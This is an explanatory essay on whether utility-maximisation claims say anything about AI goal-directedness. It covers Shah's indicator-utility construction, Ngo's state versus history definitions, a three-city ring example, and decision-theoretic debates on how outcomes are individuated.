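# Giving utility attributions content: restricting what utilities range over, or requiring the goal account to beat its rivals

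## Why any behaviour can be said to maximise a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each item in a set, with higher numbers for preferred items. Someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over water acts as if tea had the number 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choices, and AI researchers use them to describe what a machine pursues. But for any behaviour, including that of a rock or a robot that twitches at random, one can write down a utility function that the behaviour maximises. We therefore learn nothing about a system from being told that it maximises some utility function, and we need more than that to decide whether a program, an animal or a thermostat has a goal.

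### States, histories and outcomes

Much depends on the function's domain, the set of items it assigns numbers to, and writers choose it differently. A world-state is a snapshot of the world at one time. It shows how the world got there only if it contains a record, such as a log file on a disk. A history, which some sources call a trajectory, is a sequence of states (or observations) and actions from start to finish. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on whether reward signals can express every goal, writes a history as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, with an action after each observation. An outcome is whatever a theory treats as one possible result of choice, and it may be a state, a history or a group of either. In chess, the position on the board is a state, the record of all the moves is a history, and "White wins" is an outcome that covers a huge number of histories.

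A policy, finally, is a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation it could meet, including situations that never come up.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem about utility functions comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved it in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a 20% chance of tea and an 80% chance of water. The theorem starts from an agent that has preferences between lotteries, and it assumes that these preferences meet four conditions:

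- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, it ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the order unchanged.

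Given these, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

A utility function summarises preferences compactly. N outcomes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and with chance there are infinitely many lotteries over them, yet N numbers are enough to determine every comparison. But the theorem places no limit on what may count as an outcome, and it leaves open which outcomes get high numbers. It also takes the agent's preferences as given, so it cannot show that a particular machine has any. Without chance, the continuity and independence axioms do not apply, and the only remaining requirement is a consistent ranking of outcomes.

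People cite the theorem in AI debates because of coherence arguments. A coherence argument holds that an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will accept what it regards as losses, so capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the usual example of an agent that prefers apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a little to swap it for a quince, then pay again to swap the quince for a pear, and again to get the apple back. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a well-known argument of this kind for expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critical essay, sets out the inference people draw about AI: agents that no expected-utility function represents are liable to pursue strategies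 that some other available strategy beats, sufficiently advanced agents will not do so, and therefore some expected-utility function will represent them.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even if we grant all that, we learn nothing about whether the advanced agent has goals. He disputed the claim that knowing an agent is intelligent is enough to infer that it is goal-directed. He set aside the separate claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed agents anyway. His argument rests on a four-step construction.

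1. Take the system's entire policy, so that for every history h one knows which action the system would take next.
2. Let the domain consist of pairs (h, a), a history together with a next action.
3. Set U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.
4. Add up U over time. The policy collects 1 at every step, which is the most that any step can yield, and a system that departs from the policy collects less.

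The result can be called an indicator utility, which is a utility function built from a policy by giving 1 to what the policy does and 0 to everything else. The construction does not depend on what the policy is like, so it works for every policy. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that others had made the observation before Shah. One reader of his post had already been calling this a Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the hole.

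Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches. In the version he settled on in discussion, a random number generator drives the motors, and no part of the machine calculates a utility. Because the movements are random, the policy no longer names a single action, but the construction can handle this in two ways. One can count the generator's output as an observation, so that the policy is "make the twitch that corresponds to the number" and the same four steps apply. Or one can assign a utility of 1 to every movement that has some chance of occurring, so that all the possible twitches tie for best and a random choice among them is still a best choice. Either way, the robot is a perfect maximiser. It has no preferences in the everyday sense, and there is no obvious trade that would exploit it.

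Another commenter doubted that such a robot would be harmless, suggesting that if it maximises twitching, it has a reason to keep itself from breaking down, and perhaps to gather resources to do so. Shah replied that the robot is not trying to maximise anything. If it breaks, one simply says that it was maximising a utility function that assigned 1 to breaking at that moment. A third participant showed that maximising a utility function need not require self-protection, even if the function really does reward twitching. If a twitch at step t is worth 1/3ᵗ, all later twitches together are worth at most half as much, so where twitching is always possible, no amount of future twitching makes up for missing the present one. The same outward behaviour fits a function about twitching, a function about this exact series of movements and countless others, but the actions that maximise these functions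 would differ if circumstances changed.

### The earlier paper, and a repair to the construction

Shah did not claim to have invented the construction. He pointed to the bottom of page 6 of an earlier paper, Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes training a model of what a user wants and using that model to reward the agent. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy produce behaviour in H with probability 1. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Leike and colleagues found this hopeful because it means that a reward function that teaches the right behaviour always exists. They then discuss practical difficulties, such as whether a model can represent that function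 or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Shah used the same result to show how little "maximises a utility function" means.

The two versions differ in how they score the steps after a deviation. A co-author of the paper commented under Shah's post that a system that deviates from the policy should also get 0 at every later step, a clause Shah's formula lacks. The clause matters when an episode can end. Consider a program whose policy is to switch itself off at the first step and, if it is still running after that, to work. If it follows the policy, it gets 1 and the episode ends. If it stays on, it gets 0 for the first step and then 1 for each step of work, which soon adds up to more than 1. Shah's function therefore favours deviating from the policy it was built from. With the extra clause, the deviation gets 0 in total and the policy is optimal again. The paper's version gives the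 same result without an extra clause, provided that a history that leaves H never re-enters it. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming episodes that never end, where either version works.

A tidier version gives 0 to the policy's own actions and −1 to all others. The highest possible total is then 0, and the policy always achieves it, even if the episode ends early.

### Three cities on a ring

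For example, suppose three cities, A, B and C, lie on a one-way ring road that runs from A to B to C and back to A. At each step, a system either stays in its current city or moves on to the next. The world-state is only the city where the system is. A policy here is one choice per city, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. The table gives the choices in the order A, B, C, with S for stay and M for move on.

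| Policy | Run from a start at A |
|---|---|
| SSS | A, A, A, A, … |
| SSM | A, A, A, A, … |
| SMS | A, A, A, A, … |
| SMM | A, A, A, A, … |
| MSS | A, B, B, B, … |
| MSM | A, B, B, B, … |
| MMS | A, B, C, C, … |
| MMM | A, B, C, A, … |

Some of these look purposeful. MSM brings the system to B from any starting state and keeps it there. MMM circles for ever, and SSS stays where it starts.

For MMM, the construction's indicator utility gives 1 for every move and 0 for every stay. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so that the totals stay finite. A system that never pauses earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A system that leaves A, rests once at B and then resumes its rounds loses the ½ for the second step and earns 1.5. Among the eight policies, only MMM earns 2 from all three starting cities. The same calculation works for each of the other seven, with 1 for the action the policy takes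 at each city and 0 for the alternative. The policy earns 2 from every start, and a first departure from it at step t, counting from zero, lowers the total by at least 1/2ᵗ. So all eight policies are optimal, each for its own utility function over histories. Each function scores only whether the system's actions match the policy's, and places no value in itself on where the system ends up.

### What an observer has to go on

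How easily a utility function fits behaviour depends on the kind of evidence we have, and the claim that all behaviour maximises something tends to conflate three kinds.

The weakest is a single observed run. AI Impacts notes that a function ranking the observed history above all others fits any run. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, similarly notes that every physical object perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. A run does not even determine the policy. If the system starts at A and stays there, four of the eight policies remain possible. One of them, SMM, would bring it back to A from either of the other cities, while another, SSS, would leave it wherever someone put it.

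A full policy is much richer evidence, and it closes that gap. Shah's construction assumes a full policy, and a utility function still always fits, but far too many do. A function that gives every history the same number makes every policy optimal, and more interesting functions also share optimal policies. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to recover a reward machine (a small automaton that gives rewards according to progress through a task) from a known policy. It describes the problem as ill-posed because several reward machines could make the same policy optimal.

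Choices among lotteries are different, because a utility function can fail to fit them. Suppose the system picks a guaranteed trip to B over a guaranteed trip to A, but picks an even chance of A or C over an even chance of B or C. The first choice requires u(B) > u(A). The second requires ½u(A) + ½u(C) > ½u(B) + ½u(C), which reduces to u(A) > u(B). No utility function over the three cities satisfies both requirements, and the choices violate the independence axiom.

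A policy's behaviour in a single environment cannot reveal inconsistent preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* takes preferences to hold between probability distributions over histories when chance plays a part, and a policy together with an environment yields one such distribution. Observing a policy in one environment therefore shows only one choice from everything the environment made possible, and choices can violate the axioms only when there are several of them that share some options.

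### The objection from counterfactual behaviour

A reviewer of Shah's post thought the phrase "all behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization" badly misleading. The reviewer argued that coherence theorems start from some notion of resources and outcomes, and that every system counts as an expected utility maximiser only if that notion is chosen in an uninteresting way. An E. coli bacterium searching for food has to use limited energy well, and a theorem applied to it could yield predictions that turn out false. The reviewer added that it is harder to rationalise a system's behaviour with preferences over histories once one specifies its full counterfactual behaviour (what it would do in circumstances that do not arise), and that people can do this quite well for many systems.

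Shah conceded that the claim that a system maximises expected utility is not vacuous if we know the system's counterfactual behaviour. He also agreed that it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource for a particular system. But he said his conclusion still held because he was attacking an abstract argument, which assumes only that some future system is intelligent and so provides no counterfactual behaviour to examine.

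The concession was probably too quick. A full policy already covers situations that never arise, and an indicator utility fits the choices it specifies there too. Counterfactual evidence counts against a utility function only when the same outcome appears in more than one choice. Suppose a dispatcher offers the system cities in pairs, and it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking of the three cities fits these choices, but a ranking of histories does, because "went to A when B was the alternative" and "turned down A when C was the alternative" are then separate items, each with its own number. (Philosophers call this fine individuation.) So the reviewer is right provided that something fixes the list of outcomes beforehand, and nothing in the abstract argument does.

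### Two repairs, and four checks on them

One way to give utility attributions content is a domain restriction, which allows only utility functions over certain items, such as world-states. This rules out a function built to reward a system's own past actions. The other way is a comparative criterion, which allows any utility function but attributes a goal only if the goal account, which explains behaviour by what the system pursues, does better than a stated rival account of the same behaviour.

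The usual rival to a goal account is a mechanical account, which explains a system's behaviour by a rule from inputs to outputs or by its inner workings. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* notes that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone enters "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. The mechanical account already explains everything the calculator does.

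Both repairs come in many versions, and some only exclude the twitching robot as a special case. The four checks below are original to this reference.

1. The proposal excludes some behaviour. On the ring, it should turn away at least one of the eight policies.
2. It keeps recognised goals. A proposal that turned away MSM, which makes for B from anywhere and stays there, would have thrown out about as clear a case of a destination as the ring can offer.
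3. It has a reason independent of the awkward cases. "Twitching does not count" gives the right verdict on the robot and no guidance on the next odd system to come along.
4. It survives redescription of the situation. Someone may relabel city B as two places, "B on arrival" and "B after a stay", without altering a single road or movement. If the verdict on a policy changes with the labels, it depended on the observer's choice of words.

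## First option: allow only utilities over states of the world

The simplest restriction on the domain is to allow only utility functions over world-states. These functions cannot reward actions directly, so the restriction rules out Shah's construction, which requires the system's own actions to be in the domain.

A commenter under Shah's post defended this restriction. The commenter agreed that we can infer little about behaviour from utilities over histories, but expected an AI's utilities to range over world-states and thought that writers on coherence had meant this all along. Those writers' examples support this reading, because paying to travel in a circle is a mistake only if being back at the start is the same outcome as being there before the trip. Shah replied that restricting utilities to states is an extra assumption, based on intuition rather than the von Neumann-Morgenstern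 theorem. He also doubted that the restriction would be enough unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features humans care about.

The restriction suits many goals, because a snapshot of the world can show whether a room is at 20 degrees, a parcel is at its address or a king is in checkmate. But it rules out utility functions that reward actions themselves only if two further conditions hold. The state must contain no log of what the system has done, because a utility function could reward the log entry instead of the action. There must also be a clean boundary between the system and the rest of the world. Models of agents often draw this boundary by sorting everything into environment states, internal states, observations that pass inwards and actions that pass outwards. Under these conditions, nobody can credit the twitching robot with a utility function that rewards each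 twitch. Only the effects of its twitches on its surroundings can count, and random twitches are a poor way of keeping the surroundings in any particular condition.

### Ngo's two definitions

Richard Ngo tried to make the idea precise in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The paper challenges a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us, because strong optimisation removes any inconsistency that hurts the agent's performance and that a human could predict. Ngo noticed that this claim is about what agents visibly do over time, while the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem behind it is about preferences at a single moment between hypothetical lotteries. Connecting the two requires a definition of coherence for behaviour over time, and Ngo offered two.

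In the state definition, outcomes are world-states. An agent is coherent if we can give each state s a fixed value r(s) such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility of a state is

V(s) = r(s) + the expected V of the next state, under the best available action.

This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over many steps. Past events matter to such an agent only as evidence about the present or the future.

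In the history definition, outcomes are whole histories of the universe. The agent's choices may depend on the past in any way, and no set of observed choices is incoherent.

Ngo's example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, when it could have stayed put at any point. Suppose it chooses each leg for the sake of the destination, and $50 is worth k units of utility to it. The first payment requires u(San Jose) − u(San Francisco) ≥ k, and the other two legs give the same inequality for their own pairs of cities. The three left-hand sides add up to 0, so 0 ≥ 3k, which is impossible if money is worth anything to the agent. The trip is therefore incoherent if utilities range over states, but coherent if they range over histories, since the agent may rank histories with a round trip above the others. AI Impacts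 points out that people make such trips all the time. An airline that sells someone a return ticket could claim to have money-pumped the passenger, but the passenger would not be worried.

Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky must have meant utilities over states, since he used trips like this as examples of incoherence. But the restriction to states needs its own argument, and Ngo knew of no compelling one. He later came to doubt that his two definitions were useful and reworked the details, but he stood by the broad conclusion.

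### The three cities, scored by city

The ring road shows how much the state definition excludes. Ngo assumes that time has no end and that later steps count as much as earlier ones, so a system's total utility can grow without limit. The long-run average utility per step is a convenient replacement for the total. Let u(A), u(B) and u(C) be the values of being in each city. A policy is optimal if it achieves the highest possible average from every starting city. Every city can be reached from every other, so that highest average is the value of the best city.

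| Policy | Where it settles, from starts at A, B, C | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|
| SMM | A, A, A | A is best |
| MSM | B, B, B | B is best |
| MMS | C, C, C | C is best |
| SSM | A, B, A | A and B tie for best |
| SMS | A, C, C | A and C tie for best |
| MSS | B, B, C | B and C tie for best |
| SSS | A, B, C | all three are equal |
| MMM | never settles | all three are equal |

If no cities tie for best, only three of the eight policies are optimal for some utility function over cities, and each goes to one city and stays there. If two cities may tie for best, the count rises to six, because a system that likes A and B equally has no reason to leave either. If the system likes all three cities equally, all eight policies are optimal. Circling is optimal only in this case, because it earns the average of the three values, which equals the largest only if all three are the same.

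These numbers depend on using a long-run average. Suppose instead that each step counts half as much as the one before, and that A is worth 3, B 2 and C 0. A system at B gets 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 by staying and 2 + 0 + ¾ + ⅜ + … = 3.5 by crossing C to reach A. Staying is better, so SSM is optimal without any tie, and the same is true of SMS and MSS for similar values. But SSS and MMM still fit only total indifference.

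### One extra bit

We can add one bit to the state, "has just moved", so that each state is a city plus a yes or no. The roads and available moves stay the same. A utility function can now give 1 to every state where the bit is yes and 0 to the rest. Circling earns an average of 1, while every other policy eventually rests and earns 0 from then on, so MMM is uniquely optimal. Swapping the 1s and 0s makes SSS optimal, tied with the six policies that eventually rest. Each of those six was already optimal for some non-constant utility function over cities, and it remains optimal if that function ignores the bit. So with the extra bit, each of the eight policies is optimal for some non-constant utility function.

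A defender of the restriction could object that the bit is a log of actions, which the proposal forbids. But it is a very short log, and real snapshots contain many similar traces of the past. For example, a car that has just driven in has a warm engine. In physics, a complete description of a moment normally includes velocities as well as positions, so it shows which way things are moving. It is easy to exclude logs from a diagram of three cities, but in a physical world someone has to decide which traces to leave out.

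With a "just moved" bit in the state, a utility function can explain the entire circling policy, but with a clock it can explain only one run. The commenter who defended world-states under Shah's post gave the example of a utility function that favours B at one step, C at the next, A at the one after, and so on. A system that starts at A and circles is always in the favoured city. If the same policy starts at B, it is always one city ahead, whereas a system that maximised this function would wait one step and then set off.

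### Ngo's objections

Ngo first asked whether an agent's utility function might change over time, making its behaviour look inconsistent. He set this worry aside because more capable agents have more to lose from such a change, and he took several other problems more seriously.

One problem is that the state definition excludes goals that people plainly have. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Adding up a reward for each year with a reader does not capture the goal either, because a book that went unread for one year would score 999 out of 1,000 and the author would still have failed. Shah gave Ngo another example, of someone who wants to play a great song in its entirety and would not be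 satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Ngo thought that people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously also care about how things happen, and that nearly everyone does so to some extent. The goal of completing a service within a fixed time and budget also depends on how things happen. Even chess requires some history, since a player may claim a draw when a position has occurred three times, and the board alone does not show this.

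Ngo added indifference in a revised version, which means the restriction no longer rules out any behaviour. If an agent may choose freely between equally good options, any behaviour fits the function that rates all states equally, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. One could forbid functions with too many ties, but someone must then decide how many are too many. A commenter replied that ties have probability zero if we draw the values of states at random from a continuous distribution, which makes a ban less arbitrary, but admitted that the ban would still be subjective. A strict ban would also exclude some real preferences. For example, a taxi that is indifferent between waiting at two ranks behaves like SSM, but under a strict ban (with long-run averages) nobody could attribute that indifference to it.

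The revised version also has to account for beliefs, because real agents do not know everything about the current state. We can only require them to do what is best according to their beliefs, which we generally cannot observe. Suppose a system circles the ring from A. It may want to be in the same city as a parcel it can never see, and be certain that the parcel is travelling round the ring in step with it. Circling is then the best it can do, and no observation would change its mind. For any limited stretch of behaviour, some strange starting belief will similarly make that behaviour the best choice. Ngo considered requiring the starting beliefs to be reasonable, but there is no agreement about what that means.

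Finally, nothing ever returns to quite the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so the three payments were choices among different sets of states and show no inconsistency. People ignore such details when they judge each other. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call it a change of mind, although the later offer leads to a state that includes the memory of a refusal. But no coherence theorem rules out an agent that cares a great deal about that memory. As an extreme case, Ngo noted that the laws of physics appear to be reversible at the quantum level, so a complete microscopic snapshot may contain enough information to reconstruct the whole past. He did not think our expectations about AI should depend on this, but added that if they did, preferences over states would have all the same problems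 as preferences over histories.

After these repairs, the claim that optimised agents appear coherent would hold only if states were sorted by features humans find important and the agents had reasonable beliefs and not too much indifference. It would also need an exception for goals that extend over time. Ngo thought coherence theorems could no longer support a claim with so many vague terms. Instead of formal coherence, he preferred to use Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness as a predictor, which is openly subjective and does not rule out any human goals.

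### States that last longer than an instant

One could reply to the book and the song that a state need not be instantaneous. If a state can be everything that happens over a day, a century or a thousand years, these goals are about states again. But that definition lets in a great deal else too.

The shortest possible extension defines a state as the last two snapshots. We can then give the pair (s, s′) a value of 1 if the policy would bring about s′ from s, and 0 otherwise. In a deterministic world, any policy that depends only on the current snapshot earns the maximum value of 1 at every step. This is Shah's indicator utility again, with actions identified by their results. On the ring, the pair (A, B) means "moved" and (A, A) means "stayed", so two snapshots contain the extra bit and more. A policy that depends on the last ten snapshots needs a window of eleven. A window long enough for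 a song therefore readmits every policy that depends on no more history than the length of the song.

Another commenter on Ngo's post argued that the things an advanced AI cares about may form a larger class than states, but that the class cannot include all histories, since that would allow AIs that are visibly stupid. The commenter guessed that the theorem would keep most of its force over such a class. The reply was that nobody had yet made that argument. The argument needs a way to choose the class, and Wei Dai suggested grouping together histories that no optimisation process would be likely to tell apart.

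### Optimisation at a distance

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* offers a better reason for the restriction than intuition. It concerns a world that runs for a finite time, where the current state and action determine the next state and only the final state has any value. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good.

The proof uses the fact that an optimal policy always ends in the best final state it can reach. If X and Y can both be reached from two different situations, and the policy ends in X from one and in Y from the other, then X and Y must be equally good. Chains of such equalities can link further states, and if they link all the states, then all must have the same utility. The theorem's example is a policy that always stays put in a world where every state is reachable from every other at each step.

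The same reasoning applies to the ring. With two steps to go, the system can reach any city from any other by moving twice, once or not at all. MMM ends at C from A, at A from B and at B from C, so all three cities must be equally good. The same is true of SSS, which also ends in a different city from each start. SSM ends only at A or B, so C may be worse. The theorem therefore rules out SSS and MMM and allows the other six, which matches the result from long-run averages with ties allowed.

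The result depends on giving no value to anything before the end. If earlier steps could earn rewards, one could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each step heavily enough to outweigh everything later. The post therefore treats coherence as informative about systems that optimise things far away, in time or space, from their own decisions. A system that fails the test may still be maximising something, but mostly something nearby in time or space. The post compares this to electric fields: any electric field can be produced by some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in regions without charges.

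This reason doesn't depend on the case of twitching robots, and it gives some protection against the extra bit. If the final state includes "has just moved", a function that rewards the bit makes MMM optimal, but it also makes it optimal to rest until the last step and then move, because it constrains only the last action. An odometer is a more serious problem. If the final state includes the number of moves made, only moving at every step maximises a function that rewards a high reading. So the no-log condition is still necessary, even for values at a distance.

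A commenter also pointed out that coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one assumes from the start that the agent's utilities are about final states. The commenter accepted that such maximisers might be frightening, but asked why a superintelligence would be one. The reply was that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximised a utility function over things far away. That is plausible, but it applies the theorem to systems we already know to be steering the distant future, and knowing that already gives us most of the answer. The proof extends to policies that are only approximately optimal, but it fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state.

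### Future states and other preferences

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly distinguishes preferences over future states from other kinds of preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing what the world will be like after each is over, typically long after. Other preferences may also depend on what happens along the way, or on anything else.

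Byrnes's category of preferences over future states includes preferences about more than one future time. An agent that wants diamonds in one cosmic age and paperclips in the next has such preferences, as does one that cares about both the year 3000 and the year 4000. Ngo's two examples therefore fall into different categories. The author's wish is about future states, since the thousand years of readers all come after the writing is finished. The song takes place during the performance, so the musician's wish is about the performance itself. On the ring, a tour of three moves from A ends at A, just as three stays do. An agent with preferences only over what comes afterwards is indifferent between them, so one that reliably chooses the tour must care about the tour itself. Byrnes thinks people routinely have preferences of this sort. Going to a football game, for instance, is a single idea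 that covers actions, surroundings and expectations over several hours, and he expects future AIs to have ideas like it.

In the comments on one of his essays, Byrnes and several commenters argued about which kind of preference capable AIs will have. Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky and others expect powerful AIs to care purely about future states. One commenter replied that this misread them. The commenter thought that smart AIs will maximise utilities over "worlds", meaning entire courses that the universe might take, and that this is clear from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory. Byrnes answered that decision theory is about how to choose, given one's desires, and leaves open what the desires are about. The commenter then argued that a decision can affect more than the future, and mentioned Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting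 that the traveller will pay later. The traveller's disposition to pay thus influences something that happens before the payment.

Some textual evidence supports the commenters. In an earlier exchange, someone pointed out to Byrnes that a well-known paper on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) defines utility over an action, an observation and a further action, the complete history of its three-step scenario. Another commenter reread *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and found that Yudkowsky usually makes clear what the agent cares about before drawing any conclusion. For example, he describes a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved. On this reading, we first learn what an AI's goals are about from other facts, such as the tasks it is useful for, and then apply coherence arguments. Byrnes was unconvinced, but he added a caveat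 to his essay and deleted the claim about Yudkowsky.

Whoever is right about Yudkowsky, the view that utilities range over entire courses of events gives up the restriction to states. The commenter who held it wanted to exclude preferences about the agent's own actions and keep only those about how the universe unfolds, but this helps little, because on the ring the sequence of cities already reveals every move and every stay. The commenter also assumed that simpler utility functions are more likely, and in that view it is this assumption that rules out utility functions.

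### The restriction against the four checks

The restriction passes the first check if we forbid total indifference. It then rules out SSS and MMM, and it rules out three more if we forbid all ties for best. But the ban on ties is a separate rule that does not follow from the idea of a state.

On the second check, the restriction keeps MSM, the policy that heads for B, and most goals that amount to reaching or preserving some condition. It excludes the song, the book and the round trip. A night watchman who patrols three buildings behaves exactly like MMM, and few people would deny that the watchman has a goal.

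The third check requires a reason independent of the awkward cases. Optimisation at a distance is a respectable one, but it only justifies looking at distant states when we already have grounds to think that a system is steering towards them. It gives us no grounds to think this about a system we know nothing about.

The restriction fails the fourth check. We can relabel city B as two states, "B on arrival" and "B after a stay", and assign a utility of 1 to "B on arrival" and 0 to everything else. A system that circles arrives at B on every third step and gets an average utility of ⅓, while under any other policy it arrives at most once and averages 0. Before the relabelling, MMM was optimal only for a system that valued all three cities equally. Now it is the only optimal policy for a system that values arriving at B. To prevent this, we would need a rule about which differences between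 states are real, because the word "state" doesn't specify that.

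## Deciding which outcomes count as different

Behaviour can conflict with a utility function only if the same outcome appears in more than one choice, so we need a rule for when two outcomes count as the same. The relabelled city B raised this question for states, but it arises whatever the utility function ranges over. Decision theorists faced it well before AI researchers did, because they wanted to defend the transitivity axiom against cases where people seemed to have good reasons for circular preferences.

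Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes a big apple when the alternative is an orange, and an orange when the alternative is a small apple. Offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one, because the host gets whatever is left. These choices form a cycle, but they hardly seem irrational. The usual defence is that taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host a small apple.

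### Maurice's holiday

John Broome used a similar case in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) works through it in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to the mountains because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because that choice strikes him as cultured. His preferences form a cycle, so they can't be represented by assigning one number to each of the three options.

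Four numbers can represent Maurice's preferences if staying home counts as two different outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. For example, "home, having turned down Rome" could be worth 4, Rome 3, the mountains 2, and "home, having turned down the mountains" 1. Maurice then always chooses the option with the higher number.

However, this works for every agent, as it did with the dispatcher's three cities. If we label each option with the alternative it was up against, each labelled outcome occurs in exactly one choice. Three options give six outcomes for three choices, and n options give n(n − 1) outcomes for n(n − 1)/2 choices. We can then assign 1 to whatever the agent picks and 0 to whatever it turns down. This is the indicator utility applied to pairs of options instead of histories, and it means that transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

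To illustrate the problem, Filipović describes an investor called Herb, who wants only a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences are consistent.

How chances are divided causes the same trouble. Some choices among lotteries conflict with every utility function, but only if the list of possible events is fixed. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, shows this with the Ellsberg paradox, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 on red, B on green, C on red or blue, and D on green or blue. Many people choose A over B and D over C. The first choice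 suggests that they think red is more likely than green, and the second suggests the opposite.

But suppose someone slightly distrusts the experimenter and imagines 30 balls of each colour plus one brown ball, on which A and D pay and B and C do not. The four bets are then worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, and both choices are correct. Schipper concludes that even a slight mistake about how people see a problem can make an analyst completely wrong about whether they break an axiom.

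### Broome's rule

Under Broome's remedy, two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other, a difference he calls a justifier. His variant lets people divide outcomes more finely but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no justifier. The effect is much the same. If nothing justifies a preference between Maurice's two ways of staying at home, then under the first version they are a single outcome and his preferences are circular. Under the variant they must be equally good, but to fit his choices, one must be better than Rome and the other worse than the mountains.

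Broome ties justifiers to goodness. As Filipović reads him, if staying at home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, that makes the outcome worse, and Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome. Mamou applies the same rule to the same case and concludes that the two ways of staying at home are identical. So even the original example has no agreed answer until someone settles whether Maurice would be a coward. Herb's case is presumably easier, because the return on Fiat shares does not depend on what else was on offer.

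Filipović also has a harder version of the example, in which Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings brought on by a particular alternative. If it doesn't count, Maurice may ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

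One could therefore object that Broome relies on a theory of rational preference to rescue one. The objection is partly right. The reasoning in the cowardice case need not be circular, because we can first ask whether cowardice makes a holiday at home worse, without knowing Maurice's other preferences, and then check those preferences for cycles. But Filipović finds a circle in the documentary case. To know whether Maurice may distinguish the two outcomes, we must know whether feeling silly changes their value, and to know that, we must already know whether he may distinguish them.

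The objection does little harm to Broome, because he never claimed that consistency was enough. He was arguing against moderate Humeans, who follow David Hume in thinking that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference by itself. Broome argued that their consistency requirements are empty without a rule for which outcomes count as different, and that any such rule makes some single preferences irrational. The objection is a bigger problem for people who hope to learn about an AI's goals from coherence alone, because they have no theory of what is worth preferring and, if Broome is right, they need one.

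The rule is also awkward to apply to machines. We can use it to dismiss a robot's supposed preference for one twitch over another, but only by assuming that nobody could rationally have such a preference. A machine might still have a strange goal, and an observer trying to find out whether it does should not rule that out from the start.

### Dreier's imagined choices

In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier asked what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality, and he hoped to keep the Humean view. He wanted the agent to decide which outcomes count as different. According to Mamou, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that the alternative to the mountains is staying at home. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed and doesn't care, they are irrational.

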